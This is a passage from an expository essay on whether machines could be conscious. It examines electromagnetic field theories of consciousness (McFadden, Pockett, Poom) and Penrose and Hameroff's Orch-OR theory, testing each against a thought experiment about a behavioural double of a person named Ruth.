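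Searle answered a similar complaint in 1992. He distinguished between facts about the world and facts that anyone can check. Some birds navigate by the earth's magnetic field. They either feel something when they do so or they don't, though no ordinary test will reveal what it is like. He is right that there can be facts of this kind. But he also wanted normal biology to study consciousness, and Klatzmann and Doerig ask what biologists could find out about it if a Type A view were true.

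They are friendlier to Type B, the view that biology matters because it makes unique kinds of information processing possible. This view is compatible even with computational functionalism, since the right computations might turn out to need living tissue. A Type B theorist has to show that some feature is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. One proposed feature is chaos. The brain may be a chaotic system, and digital computers can't follow such systems exactly because they store numbers with limited precision. But the atmosphere is chaotic too, and computers can still simulate how hurricanes form, how large they grow and how fast they move. The theorist would have to explain why consciousness depends on the details that computers lose.

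Klatzmann and Doerig find that existing proposals tend to offer evidence that consciousness depends on a biological feature or reasons to think a machine couldn't have that feature, but not both. Experiments have linked consciousness to dendritic integration, the way a neuron's branches combine incoming signals, but nobody has shown that only living cells can perform the part of it that matters. There are arguments that other features of biology would be extremely hard to build into a machine, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on them. Klatzmann and Doerig also think that defenders of autopoiesis, which is central to Seth's strong form, need to explain what it enables a brain to do and how that affects experience. If its defenders say that it would matter even without any observable effect, they are back to Type A.

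## Electromagnetic field theories

Biological naturalists think that something about living neurons matters for experience, but they struggle to say what it is. Electromagnetic field theorists propose that it is the field that active neurons create. They disagree about whether this field affects behavior. McFadden thinks it does, so he expects a double of Ruth without the right kind of field to behave differently. Susan Pockett, of the University of Auckland, thinks that experiences are patterns in the field and has doubted whether they have any effects. If they have none, functional zombies would be very easy to create.

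### How neurons make a field

Neurons signal by moving charged atoms, or ions, through their membranes. *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process* (Pockett, 2017) describes this process in a pyramidal cell, a neuron with one very long branch, or dendrite, that runs up to the surface of the brain. When other neurons signal to the top of this dendrite, positive ions flow in and leave the fluid outside slightly negative. The same number flow out near the cell body, making the fluid there slightly positive. For a moment the cell resembles a weak battery, with an electric field between its two ends.

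One cell's field is tiny, but the fields from all the sources add up at each point, taking their directions into account. The long dendrites of pyramidal cells lie side by side, so if many of them receive signals at the same moment, their fields reinforce one another. If the signals arrive at random times, the fields mostly cancel. Alignment also matters. The branches of star-shaped stellate cells point in all directions, so these cells produce almost no combined field. In the review *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, Poom (2026) also stresses that neurons firing in synchrony won't generate waves in the field unless they are suitably aligned.

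The field can in turn affect the neurons because their membranes contain channels that open when the voltage changes. A resting neuron usually has to gain tens of millivolts to fire. McFadden (2002), in *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (Cemi) Field Theory*, estimates that the brain's own field contributes between a few microvolts and about one millivolt. That makes no difference to a resting neuron, but it can trigger one that is already on the verge of firing. He estimates that fewer than one neuron in a hundred is that close at any moment.

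An earlier paper by McFadden (2002), *Synchronous Firing and Its Influence on the Brain's Electromagnetic Field*, estimated that a single firing neuron could affect about 200 others through its field, all within a tenth of a millimetre. Clusters of neurons firing in synchrony could affect many millions. Neuroscientists call this influence ephaptic coupling, and experiments have shown that it occurs, though not how much it contributes to behaviour.

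### Integration in time and in space

McFadden's argument starts from the unity of experience. When Ruth looks at an apple, different groups of neurons register its colour and its shape, but she sees one green, round thing. The binding problem is to explain how this happens. McFadden imagines two networks, one that recognises green objects and one that recognises round ones. Connecting them with a wire allows the enlarged network to recognise objects that are both. But the wire carries only a single yes or no, which is not enough to convey either property. He concludes that nothing in the network brings greenness and roundness together.

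McFadden (2020) later made a similar argument about computers in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*. The output of an AND gate depends on both inputs, but it is only one bit and cannot record them both. By the time it appears, the inputs may already have changed. McFadden considers a program that picks out photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. When its last gate triggers the announcement of her name, its first gates may already be processing the next photograph, so the machine may never be in a physical state that contains the whole face. McFadden calls this integration in time, and he thinks that neurons communicating through synapses also integrate information only in this way.

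A field, by contrast, integrates information in space. Gravity at any point on the Earth's surface combines the effects of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun simultaneously. McFadden describes an AND gate that works this way. It has two transmitters and a receiver that responds only when both transmitters are oscillating. The receiver can be anywhere the two fields overlap, because the signals are already combined throughout that space. He proposes that consciousness is how information integrated in this way feels from the inside.

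The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because adding fields together also loses information. Just as a total of ten could come from four and six or from three and seven, the same field value at one point could come from different sets of neurons. McFadden himself noted that even a complete description of the field wouldn't be enough to work out the firing pattern behind it, because different patterns can produce the same field. The whole field contains far more information than its value at any one point, but all the neurons together also contain far more than any one neuron.

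McFadden would answer that the field is a single physical thing, whereas there are many neurons. His case depends on this claim, but physics doesn't settle it, because the equations are the same whether a field is described as a single object or as a separate value at each point in space. His comparison of the brain's field to a Wi-Fi signal, which a phone can pick up anywhere in range, is also loose. Poom points out that the brain's currents oscillate far too slowly to radiate energy as a transmitter does, and that the field they produce fades quickly with distance.

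### The part of the field that acts

Most of the brain's electromagnetic field can't plausibly be conscious. McFadden estimates that about a trillion bits of information pass through the field every second, compared with about 40 in conscious thought. He therefore identifies consciousness with only the part of the field that influences action, either directly, as in speech, or by helping to form memories that the person can report later. He calls this part conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI), which gives the theory its name.

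McFadden gives the example of someone driving home along a familiar road, who can think about work and be unaware of changing gear. He suggests that the neurons controlling the driving are then too far from their firing threshold for the field to affect them. If a child runs into the road, many neurons respond in synchrony, which puts the new information into the field. Some of the neurons controlling the driving also move closer to their threshold, where the field can affect whether they fire. The driver suddenly becomes aware of the child and consciously takes control.

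In McFadden's theory, a strong electromagnetic field is not enough for consciousness. Huge numbers of neurons fire together during an epileptic seizure, but the resulting field contains very little information, and McFadden thinks this is why seizures disrupt consciousness.

He also considered a robot whose mechanical parts do all the processing that neurons do but produce no unified field. He agreed that it would have no qualia but denied that it would behave like a person. Without the field's influence on its actions, it would be "an automaton without a conscious 'will'", and people could easily tell the difference. So he rejects step 2 of the reductio, at least for doubles that copy only the signals neurons send one another through synapses.

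This reply doesn't cover every double. The field affects a neuron by slightly changing its voltage, and another device could make the same change. Suppose each chip in the head of Ruth's double receives a small correction, equal to what Ruth's field would have contributed at that moment. The double would then do everything Ruth does, but it would have no unified field, so on McFadden's theory it would be a functional zombie that feels nothing. McFadden can avoid this result only by arguing that nobody could supply the corrections.

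### Pockett's patterns

Pockett's simpler theory holds that an experience is identical with a certain pattern in the electromagnetic field, as lightning is identical with an electric discharge. Pockett (2023) uses that comparison in *What are Conscious Sensations?* to explain that she wants to know what sensations are, not just what accompanies them. Only brains produce the right patterns at present, but she thinks hardware could too.

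Pockett's evidence comes partly from the timing of perception. She explains that signals from the senses reach the cortex within about 20 milliseconds, but produce no large field because they arrive mainly at stellate cells. After further processing, signals return to the same area from other parts of the brain, starting at about 80 to 100 milliseconds. These arrive at the tops of the pyramidal cells and do produce a large field. If researchers disrupt the primary visual cortex with a magnetic pulse at about 100 milliseconds, people can respond to a stimulus without consciously seeing it, a condition called blindsight. So experience seems to depend on the stage at which the large field appears. But the returning signals are also present at that stage, so someone who attributes experience to those signals rather than the field can explain the results just as well.

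Not all of the brain's field patterns are experiences, so Pockett has to say which ones are. In *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, Pockett (2012) acknowledged that the theory had not yet been able to do this and offered a hypothesis. The blog Conscious Entities (2012) summarises the proposed pattern as a layered shape, with a negative region at the top, followed by positive, neutral and positive regions below.

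McFadden reports that by 2002 Pockett had come to doubt that the conscious field influences the firing of neurons. She cited experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, in which electrical activity in the brain began to build up before people were aware of intending to move. McFadden replied that every cause has earlier causes, and that the field could still be a necessary step in causing the movement. In 2017 Pockett accepted that there was a great deal of evidence that the brain's fields affect the brain itself, but still argued that people begin and carry out voluntary actions unconsciously.

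If the conscious field has no effect on behaviour, removing it would leave a functional zombie. Ruth's double would say "It throbs" for the same reasons as Ruth, whose pain plays no part in making her say it. Shanahan's complaint about high Φ would apply fully to the field. The zombie could also match Ruth down to the firing of every neuron. It could even have living neurons, which would make it harder for a biological naturalist to deny that it was conscious.

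Pockett's own objection to McFadden is that he relies too much on information, which she argues is abstract. A copy of Dante's *Inferno* carries information but is itself only paper and ink. This matters for duplicates because McFadden holds that the brain's field contains the same information as the firing of its neurons. If that information were enough for experience, a chip double could have experience without any special field. To rule that out, McFadden has to insist that experience requires the physical field itself.

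### The same wiring in two layouts

Suppose engineers grow two networks of 1,000 living neurons each, as stand-ins for two whole brains. Both have the same connections, and the engineers adjust these so that each signal takes as long to arrive in one network as its counterpart does in the other. In the first network, all the neurons point the same way. In the second, half of them point the opposite way and are evenly mixed with the rest.

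At a point some distance away, let each active neuron contribute a field of strength *e*. When all the neurons in the first network are active together, the total is 1,000*e*. In the second network, 500 contributions of +*e* and 500 of −*e* add up to zero. (In practice the cancellation would not be perfect, and each neuron would still have a field close to its own membrane. If the neurons pointed in random directions, the total would typically be about 32*e*, the square root of 1,000 times *e*.)

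Suppose the first network's field has the pattern that Pockett identifies with a toothache. On her theory, the first network is in pain and the second is not. If the field has no effect on firing, the two networks will always do exactly the same thing, and the second is a functional zombie even though the engineers replaced none of its neurons.

On McFadden's theory, the two networks would soon behave differently. If a neuron's synapses bring it to within half a millivolt of firing, the field in the first network adds the missing half millivolt and the neuron fires. In the second network, which has no field, the neuron doesn't fire, and perhaps neither do some of the neurons it would have triggered. The engineers could make the networks behave alike again by giving each such neuron in the second network an electrode that supplies the missing voltage at the right moment. The second network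 would then be a zombie on McFadden's theory too, but only because the electrodes replaced the field's effect on firing.

Alternatively, the field in the first network may never affect whether any neuron fires, in which case the two networks would match without any electrodes. But McFadden counts a field as conscious only if it influences action, so he would have to say that neither network was conscious.

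Poom accepts that layout matters in this way, and thinks that architectures with similar causal structure whose fields only cancel would not have conscious experiences. Poom also describes a more extreme case, a brain whose connections are replaced by optical fibres and whose neurons are spread through a volume the size of the Earth, with about 10 cubic kilometres for each. Poom argues that the timing could stay the same because light is so much faster than nerve signals. The neurons could even swap places as long as they kept their connections. A computational functionalist has no reason to think that this brain would lose its experiences, but Poom doubts that it could have a unified experience.

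It seems absurd to a functionalist that turning neurons upside down could abolish a pain without changing any of the signals between them. A field theorist can reply that turning some magnets in a set around changes their combined field without changing any single magnet. If pain is a feature of the neurons' combined field, turning some of them over should change the pain too. The analogy shows that the view is coherent but gives no reason to believe it. If two people's brains differed in the way the two networks do, both people would complain of toothache, and on Pockett's theory one of them would be wrong about being in pain.

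### Why a computer's own fields do not count

Computers also generate electromagnetic fields, so field theorists have to explain why those fields wouldn't make Ruth's chip double conscious. Computers rely on these fields to carry their signals. McFadden notes that electrons drift along a wire at only about a millimetre per second, while the signal travels at nearly the speed of light, so an electromagnetic wave must be carrying it. This is hard to reconcile with his later prediction that no computer "that computes solely through matter" will ever be conscious, since by his own account ordinary computers use fields as well as matter. He needs to say instead that ordinary computers make no use of a field that many components share.

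As McFadden (2025) explains in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, engineers go to great lengths to prevent stray fields from making computer components interfere with one another. The brain had no designer to prevent this, so as brains grew larger and more densely packed, their neurons were bound to interfere with one another. Natural selection could make use of this interference wherever it helped.

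A computer's electromagnetic fields do not influence its computation. In 2002 McFadden imagined a conventional supercomputer as complex as the human brain, with fields about as rich as the brain's. He thought these fields would still have "field awareness", meaning they would be aware of the information they contained but could not affect anything the machine did. He reserved the word "consciousness" for fields that can communicate.

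The supercomputer in the reductio would therefore not strictly be a zombie, because McFadden equated awareness with what Chalmers calls experience. The machine might insist that it was conscious for reasons unrelated to its fields, while the fields had experiences that it could never report. By 2020 McFadden was calling awareness "meaningless unless it can communicate". That is a sensible rule about what scientists can study, but it gives no reason to think that fields feel nothing when they cannot communicate, since a pain that nobody could report would still be a pain.

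Pockett doesn't think an experience has to influence anything, so she can't dismiss a computer's fields for lack of influence. She has to say that they have the wrong structure. If she is right about the layered shape, this is a clear answer, because the shape comes from the way the cortex is built and there is no reason to expect it in an ordinary chip. But hardware that produced the shape and did nothing else would then have an experience. McFadden also appeals to structure when critics ask about toasters. He replies that a toaster's field is not complex enough to encode complex computations and cannot communicate thoughts.

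### Machines that compute with fields

McFadden thinks that engineers could build a conscious machine by giving it the kind of field that ordinary computers lack. In 2025 he proposed a three-layer hybrid of a digital computer and a field computer. The first layer consists of ordinary logic circuits, which also generate fields. In the second, the waves of these fields reinforce or cancel one another, which processes the information they carry. The third feeds the result back to the logic circuits, using components such as transistors that respond to the surrounding field. This loop imitates one that he believes exists in the brain. He hopes the machine would also have the general intelligence that he thinks digital computers lack.

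McFadden calls the design "very sketchy", and he lists some of the obstacles. Outside signals could disrupt the fields, so the machine would need shielding and ways of correcting errors. Nobody has a method for training a computer of this kind. He therefore suggests that engineers might learn from artificial evolution, as in the experiments by Adrian Thompson that Seth also discusses. One of Thompson's chips evolved over about 5,000 generations to tell two musical tones apart. It used only 32 of the 100 cells available, and some of those 32 had no wires connecting them to the rest, yet the chip failed without them. The likeliest explanation was that they were affecting the other cells through their fields. (In 2020 McFadden told the story differently and said that the chip had made use of a radio playing in the laboratory.)

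The chip shows that an electronic circuit can use field effects, but not that this produces experience. If McFadden's theory is right, a double of Ruth with a sufficiently brain-like hybrid computer in its head would feel the toothache. Unlike Seth, he doesn't think consciousness requires living cells, or even neurons. Pockett also thinks artificial consciousness is possible, but she has urged researchers to stop studying the nature of sensations because she expects people to use the results in dystopian ways.

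### Where one subject's field ends

McFadden and Pockett both locate experience in the electromagnetic field. The field's continuity helps to explain the unity of experience but makes it hard to say where one mind stops and the next begins. McFadden says that the universe has a single electromagnetic field. When a dentist leans over Ruth, who has a toothache, the field is continuous between their heads, but their minds are separate and the dentist does not feel her pain.

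The brain's field fades quickly with distance, and the skull weakens it further, but Poom points out that it fades gradually and has no sharp edge. Poom mentions two kinds of solution. The field might contain topological boundaries, which would divide it into regions because of its shape. Or there might be a threshold, such as a minimum level of coherent oscillation or integrated information. A threshold would need justification, since it is hard to see why a slight weakening of the field should mark where a person ends.

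McFadden could instead say that a field belongs to whoever or whatever it influences. Ruth's field influences her neurons and not the dentist's. But McFadden also imagines a computer X that generates a field and a computer Y that takes in the field's information and uses it. He predicts that Y would be conscious and X would not. So the field would belong to Y, even though X produced it. This makes the boundary of a mind depend on the field's function, which is surprising for a theory about substrate.

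Split-brain patients are a real example of the problem. After surgeons cut the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, these patients sometimes seem to have two separate streams of consciousness, though the halves are still side by side. McFadden explains that the field of a few neurons doesn't reach far, so conscious information can cross the brain only if chains of synchronised neurons relay it, and the operation cuts those chains. This is reasonable, but it weakens his argument about binding, because if the two halves of a normal brain need neurons to unite them, the field can't unify experience alone.

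Poom uses the field to explain the opposite finding. Some research suggests that split-brain patients still behave as a single conscious agent, although they can't combine what they see on the left with what they see on the right. Poom suggests that slow oscillations in the field might cross between the brain's hemispheres while fast ones can't. Researchers still disagree about whether these patients have one mind or two, and for now field theorists can explain either answer.

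Poom's own hypothesis is that slow, widespread oscillations, such as the alpha rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second, provide the experience of empty space around us, and that faster, more local ones fill it with colours, shapes and sounds. Alpha rhythms continue under anaesthesia, though they are less synchronised across the brain, so they can't be enough for consciousness by themselves. Poom considers the evidence linking fields to experience abundant, but admits that neurons and their fields are so closely connected that it is hard to separate their effects. Most field theorists also haven't specified which configurations of the field are conscious, so they can't say how far engineers could rearrange Ruth's neurons before her toothache disappeared.

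## Orch-OR: experience as quantum collapse in microtubules

McFadden expects a double of Ruth without the right field to behave differently from her. Roger Penrose makes the bolder claim that conscious thought depends on a physical process no computer can imitate, so a double run by a computer would eventually behave differently from her, however well it was engineered. In their Orch-OR theory, he and Stuart Hameroff propose that this process is quantum collapse in the microtubules of neurons. Orch-OR makes a particular physical event necessary for experience, but Penrose, unlike Searle, mostly denies that functional zombies are possible, though his view leaves room for some.

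### Superposition and collapse

An electron can be in a state that combines two alternatives, such as being here and being there, which physicists call a superposition. If ψ₁ is the state of being here and ψ₂ the state of being there, the electron can be in the state αψ₁ + βψ₂, where the numbers α and β give the weight of each alternative. Until someone measures the electron, this state changes smoothly and without randomness, according to Schrödinger's equation. Someone who measures the electron's position finds it either here, with probability |α|², or there, with probability |β|². The jump from the combination to a single alternative is called collapse.

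Standard quantum theory uses both rules but doesn't explain when the second replaces the first. A measuring device also consists of electrons, protons and neutrons, so it too should follow Schrödinger's equation and end up in a superposition of two readings. Erwin Schrödinger illustrated the problem with a cat in a box whose life depends on whether a radioactive atom decays. According to his equation, the cat should be both alive and dead. Some physicists answer that collapse is only a change in what the observer knows, and others argue that both outcomes happen, in separate worlds. A few have suggested that a conscious observer causes the collapse.

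Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, reverse that last suggestion. They think collapse gives rise to consciousness. They call collapse "objective reduction" because they think it is a real physical event that needs no observer.

Penrose thinks gravity sets the time of collapse. In general relativity, mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two places should produce two slightly different curvatures at once. He argues that this is unstable, and that the superposition collapses sooner the more the two alternatives differ. The physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier proposed a similar scheme. The average time before collapse, τ, is

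τ ≈ ħ / E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a rigid object in two positions, E_G is the energy it would take to move one copy of the object from the first position to the second against the gravity of another copy that stays at the first.

A single isolated electron might stay in superposition for thousands of years, while a ten-kilogram cat would stay in one for less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. τ is only an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom. In 2014 no experiment was sensitive enough to test the formula.

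### What happens in the microtubules

Microtubules are hollow cylinders about 25 nanometres wide that help a cell keep its shape and serve as tracks for moving cargo. They consist of a peanut-shaped protein called tubulin, usually arranged in 13 columns side by side, and a neuron contains about a billion tubulins. Hameroff had suggested that each tubulin could represent a 0 or a 1, and that patterns of these states could pass along the tube as steps in a computation. In early versions of Orch-OR, the protein changed shape to switch between the two states. Hameroff and Penrose now rely on shifts in its electrons, or in their spin, which would produce much less heat.

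Penrose and Hameroff propose that a tubulin can also be in a superposition of its two states. Signals arriving at a neuron first set its tubulins to particular states. Many tubulins then enter a superposition together and become entangled, so a single quantum state describes them all. While the neuron adds up its inputs, this quantum state develops according to Schrödinger's equation and carries out something like a quantum computation. When it collapses, one pattern of tubulin states remains, a moment of experience occurs, and the pattern influences whether the neuron fires. The entanglement may extend to neighbouring neurons through gap junctions (small channels between cells), so one collapse could involve many neurons.

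Collapse also happens in ordinary objects such as rocks and teacups. Hameroff and Penrose think that every collapse comes with a brief "proto-conscious" experience, but that most of these experiences have no content. Ordinary superpositions quickly become entangled with their surroundings, whose random disturbances determine the result of the collapse. They think real consciousness requires an "orchestrated" collapse, in which the superposition is organised, carries information that the brain can use, and stays isolated until it reaches the threshold by itself. Many physicists doubt that a warm brain could isolate a superposition for long enough.

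In a reply to critics, Penrose (1996) also considers why the liver isn't conscious even though its cells contain microtubules. He points out that in most cells the microtubules spread out from a centre and constantly grow and shrink, whereas those in neurons lie roughly parallel and are mostly stable.

### How many tubulins a conscious moment takes

Hameroff and Penrose often use 25 milliseconds as the length of a conscious moment, because brain rhythms of about 40 cycles per second tend to accompany consciousness. Putting this into the formula gives

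E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) / 0.025 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules.

That is about a trillionth of the typical heat energy of one molecule at body temperature. Critics have asked how so little energy could affect a protein. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G doesn't push anything and only determines how long the superposition lasts. (They give the energy as about 10⁻²⁹ joules, which is over 2,000 times too large for their own formula.)

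They estimate how much matter this requires by supposing that each carbon nucleus in a tubulin is in two positions about a nucleus's width apart. One nucleus then contributes about Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus (2 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms) and a is its radius, which they take to be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. This comes to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so the superposition needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins are enough. That is 20,000 nuclei per tubulin, the right order of magnitude for a protein of its size.

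If a thousandth of the tubulins in each neuron take part, 20,000 neurons can supply the number required. Other researchers have estimated that a conscious event involves 10,000 to 100,000 neurons. This match is not evidence for the theory, because Hameroff and Penrose assumed the figure of a thousandth. A moment lasting half a second would need only about a billion tubulins, because longer moments require less energy.

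In 2014 Penrose and Hameroff added a version in which the superposition doesn't have to last as long. Two vibrations with slightly different frequencies produce a slow beat, as two badly tuned strings do. Vibrations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles per second would beat 40 times a second, and each superposition might last only a hundred-millionth of a second. But a collapse that fast needs far more matter, which they estimate at roughly a billion neurons, or one per cent of the brain. They call all these figures "extremely rough".

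### Four views about computers and awareness

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose distinguished four views:

- **A.** Carrying out the right computation is enough for awareness.
- **B.** Awareness comes from the brain's physical action. A computer could simulate that action, but the simulation would not be aware.
- **C.** Awareness comes from the brain's physical action, and no computer could even simulate that action properly.
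- **D.** No scientific account of awareness is possible.

A is computational functionalism. Penrose attributes B to Searle and holds C himself. Searle (1995) describes their disagreement the same way in *The Mystery of Consciousness*.

Penrose (1990) had already taken this position in a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*. He understood Searle to argue that a computer could in principle simulate the brain, because the brain is a physical system that follows precise mathematical laws. Penrose objected that a law can be mathematically precise and still not be computable, meaning that no step-by-step procedure can work out its results.

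In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients* (1996), Penrose uses a toy universe to show that "lawful" and "computable" mean different things. Mathematicians have proved that no single procedure can decide, for every algebraic equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. In the toy universe, what happens next always depends on whether a certain equation has such a solution. Its future would be completely fixed, but no computer could predict it. Penrose doesn't think the real universe works like this.

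Penrose thinks that the brain goes beyond computation because of an argument from Gödel's theorem about what mathematicians can understand. Collapse is the only place he finds in physics where something non-computable could happen. In standard quantum theory, the outcome of a collapse is random. Penrose expects a future theory in which the choice among the superposed states is neither random nor computable, at least when the superposition is well isolated. Collapse would then produce Ruth's experience and help determine what she does next, in a way that no computer could reproduce.

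### Why the robot should give itself away

Penrose therefore rejects step 2 of the reductio for every double run by an ordinary computer, even one that only has to match Ruth's outward behaviour. In 1990 he wrote that the outward signs of consciousness "could never even be properly simulated by mere computation". In a later review of a book by David Chalmers, he asked why people who can imagine zombies don't conclude that an unconscious being would have to behave differently from a conscious one. He added that he could "imagine" a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, which doesn't make one possible.

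Penrose also takes behaviour seriously as evidence. In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He compares the interrogator to an astronomer trying to find the mass of a distant star. The star has a definite mass whether or not anyone can measure it, and a computer is either conscious or not, whatever the interrogator decides. But people normally judge that others are conscious by conversing with them, so he thought that, without a better theory of consciousness, the case for accepting a pass as a sign of consciousness was "fairly strong". In 1996 he added that a scientist should suspect that any system that reproduces the outward effects of consciousness is also conscious.

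Like the critics in step 4, Penrose therefore finds it implausible that something could behave exactly like a conscious person without being conscious. But he concludes that the computer could never behave that way, not that it would be conscious, as they do.

In 1990 Penrose guessed that no computer of the present kind would properly pass the Turing test, by surviving extensive questioning, at least in the foreseeable future. That prediction looks far less safe now that computers have become so much better at conversation. If a computer passed every test that anyone could devise, a defender of Orch-OR could accept that it was conscious, and so that consciousness does not require collapse in anything like microtubules. Or the defender could say that Orch-OR is the better theory Penrose was waiting for and that it overrides the test, in which case the computer would be a functional zombie.

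Penrose's case for non-computable processes also has a gap. He admits that he has been able to argue for them only in connection with understanding. He believes that other aspects of consciousness need them too, but he has no similar argument for pain. So Ruth's dentist shouldn't expect to identify a computer-run double by asking about its tooth, because a program could easily complain of throbbing. A question that takes real understanding, such as one about unfamiliar mathematics, would be a better test.

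### Mimics with a time limit

Penrose accepts that a computer could do much of what the brain does, so he has no objection to unconscious machines that copy part of a person's behaviour. In *Between The Motion And The Act*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995) argues that Penrose must accept more than this. Maudlin quotes Penrose's claim that a robot's lack of consciousness "ought ultimately to reveal itself, after a sufficiently long interrogation". Maudlin's counterexample is a computer that stores Penrose's answers to every interrogation short enough for Penrose to follow, which is in effect Block's Aunt Bertha machine with Penrose in place of the aunt.

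Penrose had considered a similar machine that recites mathematical theorems. He replied that a computer might produce the right output by chance, but only against enormous odds. Maudlin rightly finds this puzzling, since a machine with stored answers doesn't need luck. Penrose could say, as Block did, that the machine's apparent intelligence comes from whoever supplied the answers, but it would still be an unconscious machine that no interrogator could expose within the time allowed. Penrose has to accept this zombie, but so does nearly every other theorist, so it does little to weaken his position.

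Maudlin's next objection is more serious. Even if no computer can simulate what happens inside a brain, one might still produce the same behaviour in another way. He imagines a super-mathematician who checks the whole numbers one after another to see whether every one is the sum of four squares. No ordinary computer could finish this infinite task, but one could still give the correct answer, "yes", by another method. As Penrose states it, C is about the brain's physical action. To rule out functional zombies, he also needs the stronger claim that no computer could match the resulting behaviour.

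### Non-computable machines without experience

A machine might also go beyond ordinary computation without orchestrated collapses. Alan Turing described a computer with an "oracle", an imaginary component that can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, which no ordinary computer can do. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether such a computer would perceive the redness of red any better than one without an oracle. It is hard to see why it would. If engineers could use an oracle to make a double match Ruth, Orch-OR would imply that the double felt nothing.

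Penrose replies that his argument from Gödel's theorem also applies to machines with oracles, and even to machines with more powerful oracles that answer questions about the first machines. If so, adding an oracle wouldn't be enough to match human understanding. He also thinks collapse is the only place where non-computability could enter physics, which would mean nobody could build the machine without it.

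But engineers might use collapse in only one component, with an ordinary computer running most of the double and sending difficult questions to a small, isolated quantum device. Hameroff and Penrose require an orchestrated superposition to carry cognitive information and be capable of integration and computation. They don't say how much of a system's thinking has to happen inside the superposition, so it is unclear whether this double would be conscious or a zombie.

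Under Orch-OR, a machine that used collapse the way the brain does would be conscious. According to *The ascendancy of man* (Patel, 1995), Penrose told an interviewer that a genuinely intelligent device might be possible, and might not even be biological, but wouldn't work by computing. He had written in 1990 that such a device would have to be conscious to be properly intelligent. Ruth's double should therefore feel the toothache if it had such a device in its head.

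### Collapse without non-computability

Someone could accept that experiences are collapses in microtubules but reject Penrose's claim that the outcomes are non-computable. The formula for the collapse time τ doesn't require them to be. Hameroff and Penrose treat the exact moment of collapse as random, and Penrose acknowledges that a scheme very close to his own leaves everything to chance. He calls his physical reasons for expecting the complete theory to be non-computable "far from conclusive". He also agrees that quantum computers do nothing non-computable, so quantum computation in the microtubules would not support his claim. According to *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, the mainstream view is that a computer with no practical limits could simulate the brain's physical processes to any desired accuracy.

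Without non-computability, classical duplicates become possible at every grain. An ordinary computer can do whatever a quantum computer does, given enough time and memory, and a source of random numbers can replace the random outcomes of collapse. The double would only have to make each choice with the same probability as Ruth, since she too might have chosen differently if her collapses had gone differently. It could also match her neuron by neuron, if its chips fired in the same patterns with the same probabilities. It would have no orchestrated collapses, so according to this version of Orch-OR it would be a functional zombie. This would make the theory a form of B, and its defenders would have to answer the reductio as Searle does.

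They could still point out that describing a general superposition of just 300 two-state tubulins takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. That would be a practical obstacle only if Ruth's brain used quantum computation to do something no classical machine could do fast enough. The double only has to behave as she does, or fire as her neurons do, and there may be much easier ways to achieve that than keeping track of her tubulins.

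### Hameroff's autopilot

In a list of things that a theory of consciousness has to explain, Hameroff and Penrose write that humans "could have evolved as full-time non-conscious 'zombies'" performing complex behaviours on autopilot. This doesn't necessarily concede that functional zombies are possible, because a creature on autopilot might do many complicated things without doing everything that a conscious person does. In particular, if Penrose is right, it would lack understanding.

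They accept that ordinary signalling between neurons may explain much of the brain's unconscious activity. In Hameroff's "conscious pilot" model, consciousness moves around the brain. Gap junctions open and close, creating a shifting zone of neurons with synchronised electrical activity, and orchestrated collapses happen only in this zone. When McFadden's driver is thinking about work, the zone would be away from the neurons that control the driving, and it would reach them when the child runs into the road.

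On this model, the same neurons can work with or without consciousness, and at any moment part of everyone's brain is behaving like a limited kind of zombie. It doesn't follow that a whole person could live that way. Hameroff and Penrose think that collapse changes which neurons fire, so driving on autopilot should differ from conscious driving in more than how it feels. They also suspect that microtubules throughout biology carry out useful quantum computations that never reach the threshold for a conscious moment, which would mean that quantum computation alone isn't enough for experience.

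Mind Matters' *Human Consciousness May Not Be Computable* (2018) quotes Hameroff as saying that the theory conflicts with a major premise of strong AI (Penrose's view A). But the theory doesn't restrict consciousness to living cells on Earth. Hameroff and Penrose consider it conceivable that orchestrated collapses could occur in beings like those in Robert Forward's science fiction novels, who live on the surface of a neutron star and go through life about a million times faster than humans.

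### Experience when superpositions form

In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and colleagues propose that experience arises when a superposition forms, whereas Hameroff and Penrose place it at the collapse. For example, Hameroff and Penrose suggest that when a person looks at the drawing that can be seen as either a vase or two faces, the brain first holds both possibilities in an unconscious superposition, and the person consciously sees one of them when it collapses. According to Neven and colleagues, the experience would come when the superposition forms.

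Quantum computers form superpositions whenever they run, so on this proposal they should already have some kind of experience, whatever they are computing. The proposal also doesn't depend on non-computable physics, so it gives no reason to think an ordinary computer couldn't behave like Ruth. Small superpositions form all the time in ordinary matter, including computer chips, so her double might contain countless tiny experiences. But Neven and colleagues rely on entanglement to unite an experience, and without large-scale entanglement these tiny experiences would not combine into one subject who feels a toothache.

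## Do brain fields and microtubules affect behaviour?

McFadden predicts that a double without the right field would not behave like Ruth, and Penrose predicts the same of a double without the right collapses. These predictions depend on the field or the collapses affecting what Ruth does.

Supporters of both theories cite a good deal of experimental evidence, but it is easy to misread. An experiment may show that a field changes when neurons fire, or that a quantum effect occurs in a microtubule, without showing anything about experience.

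### Gold foil, wires and mica

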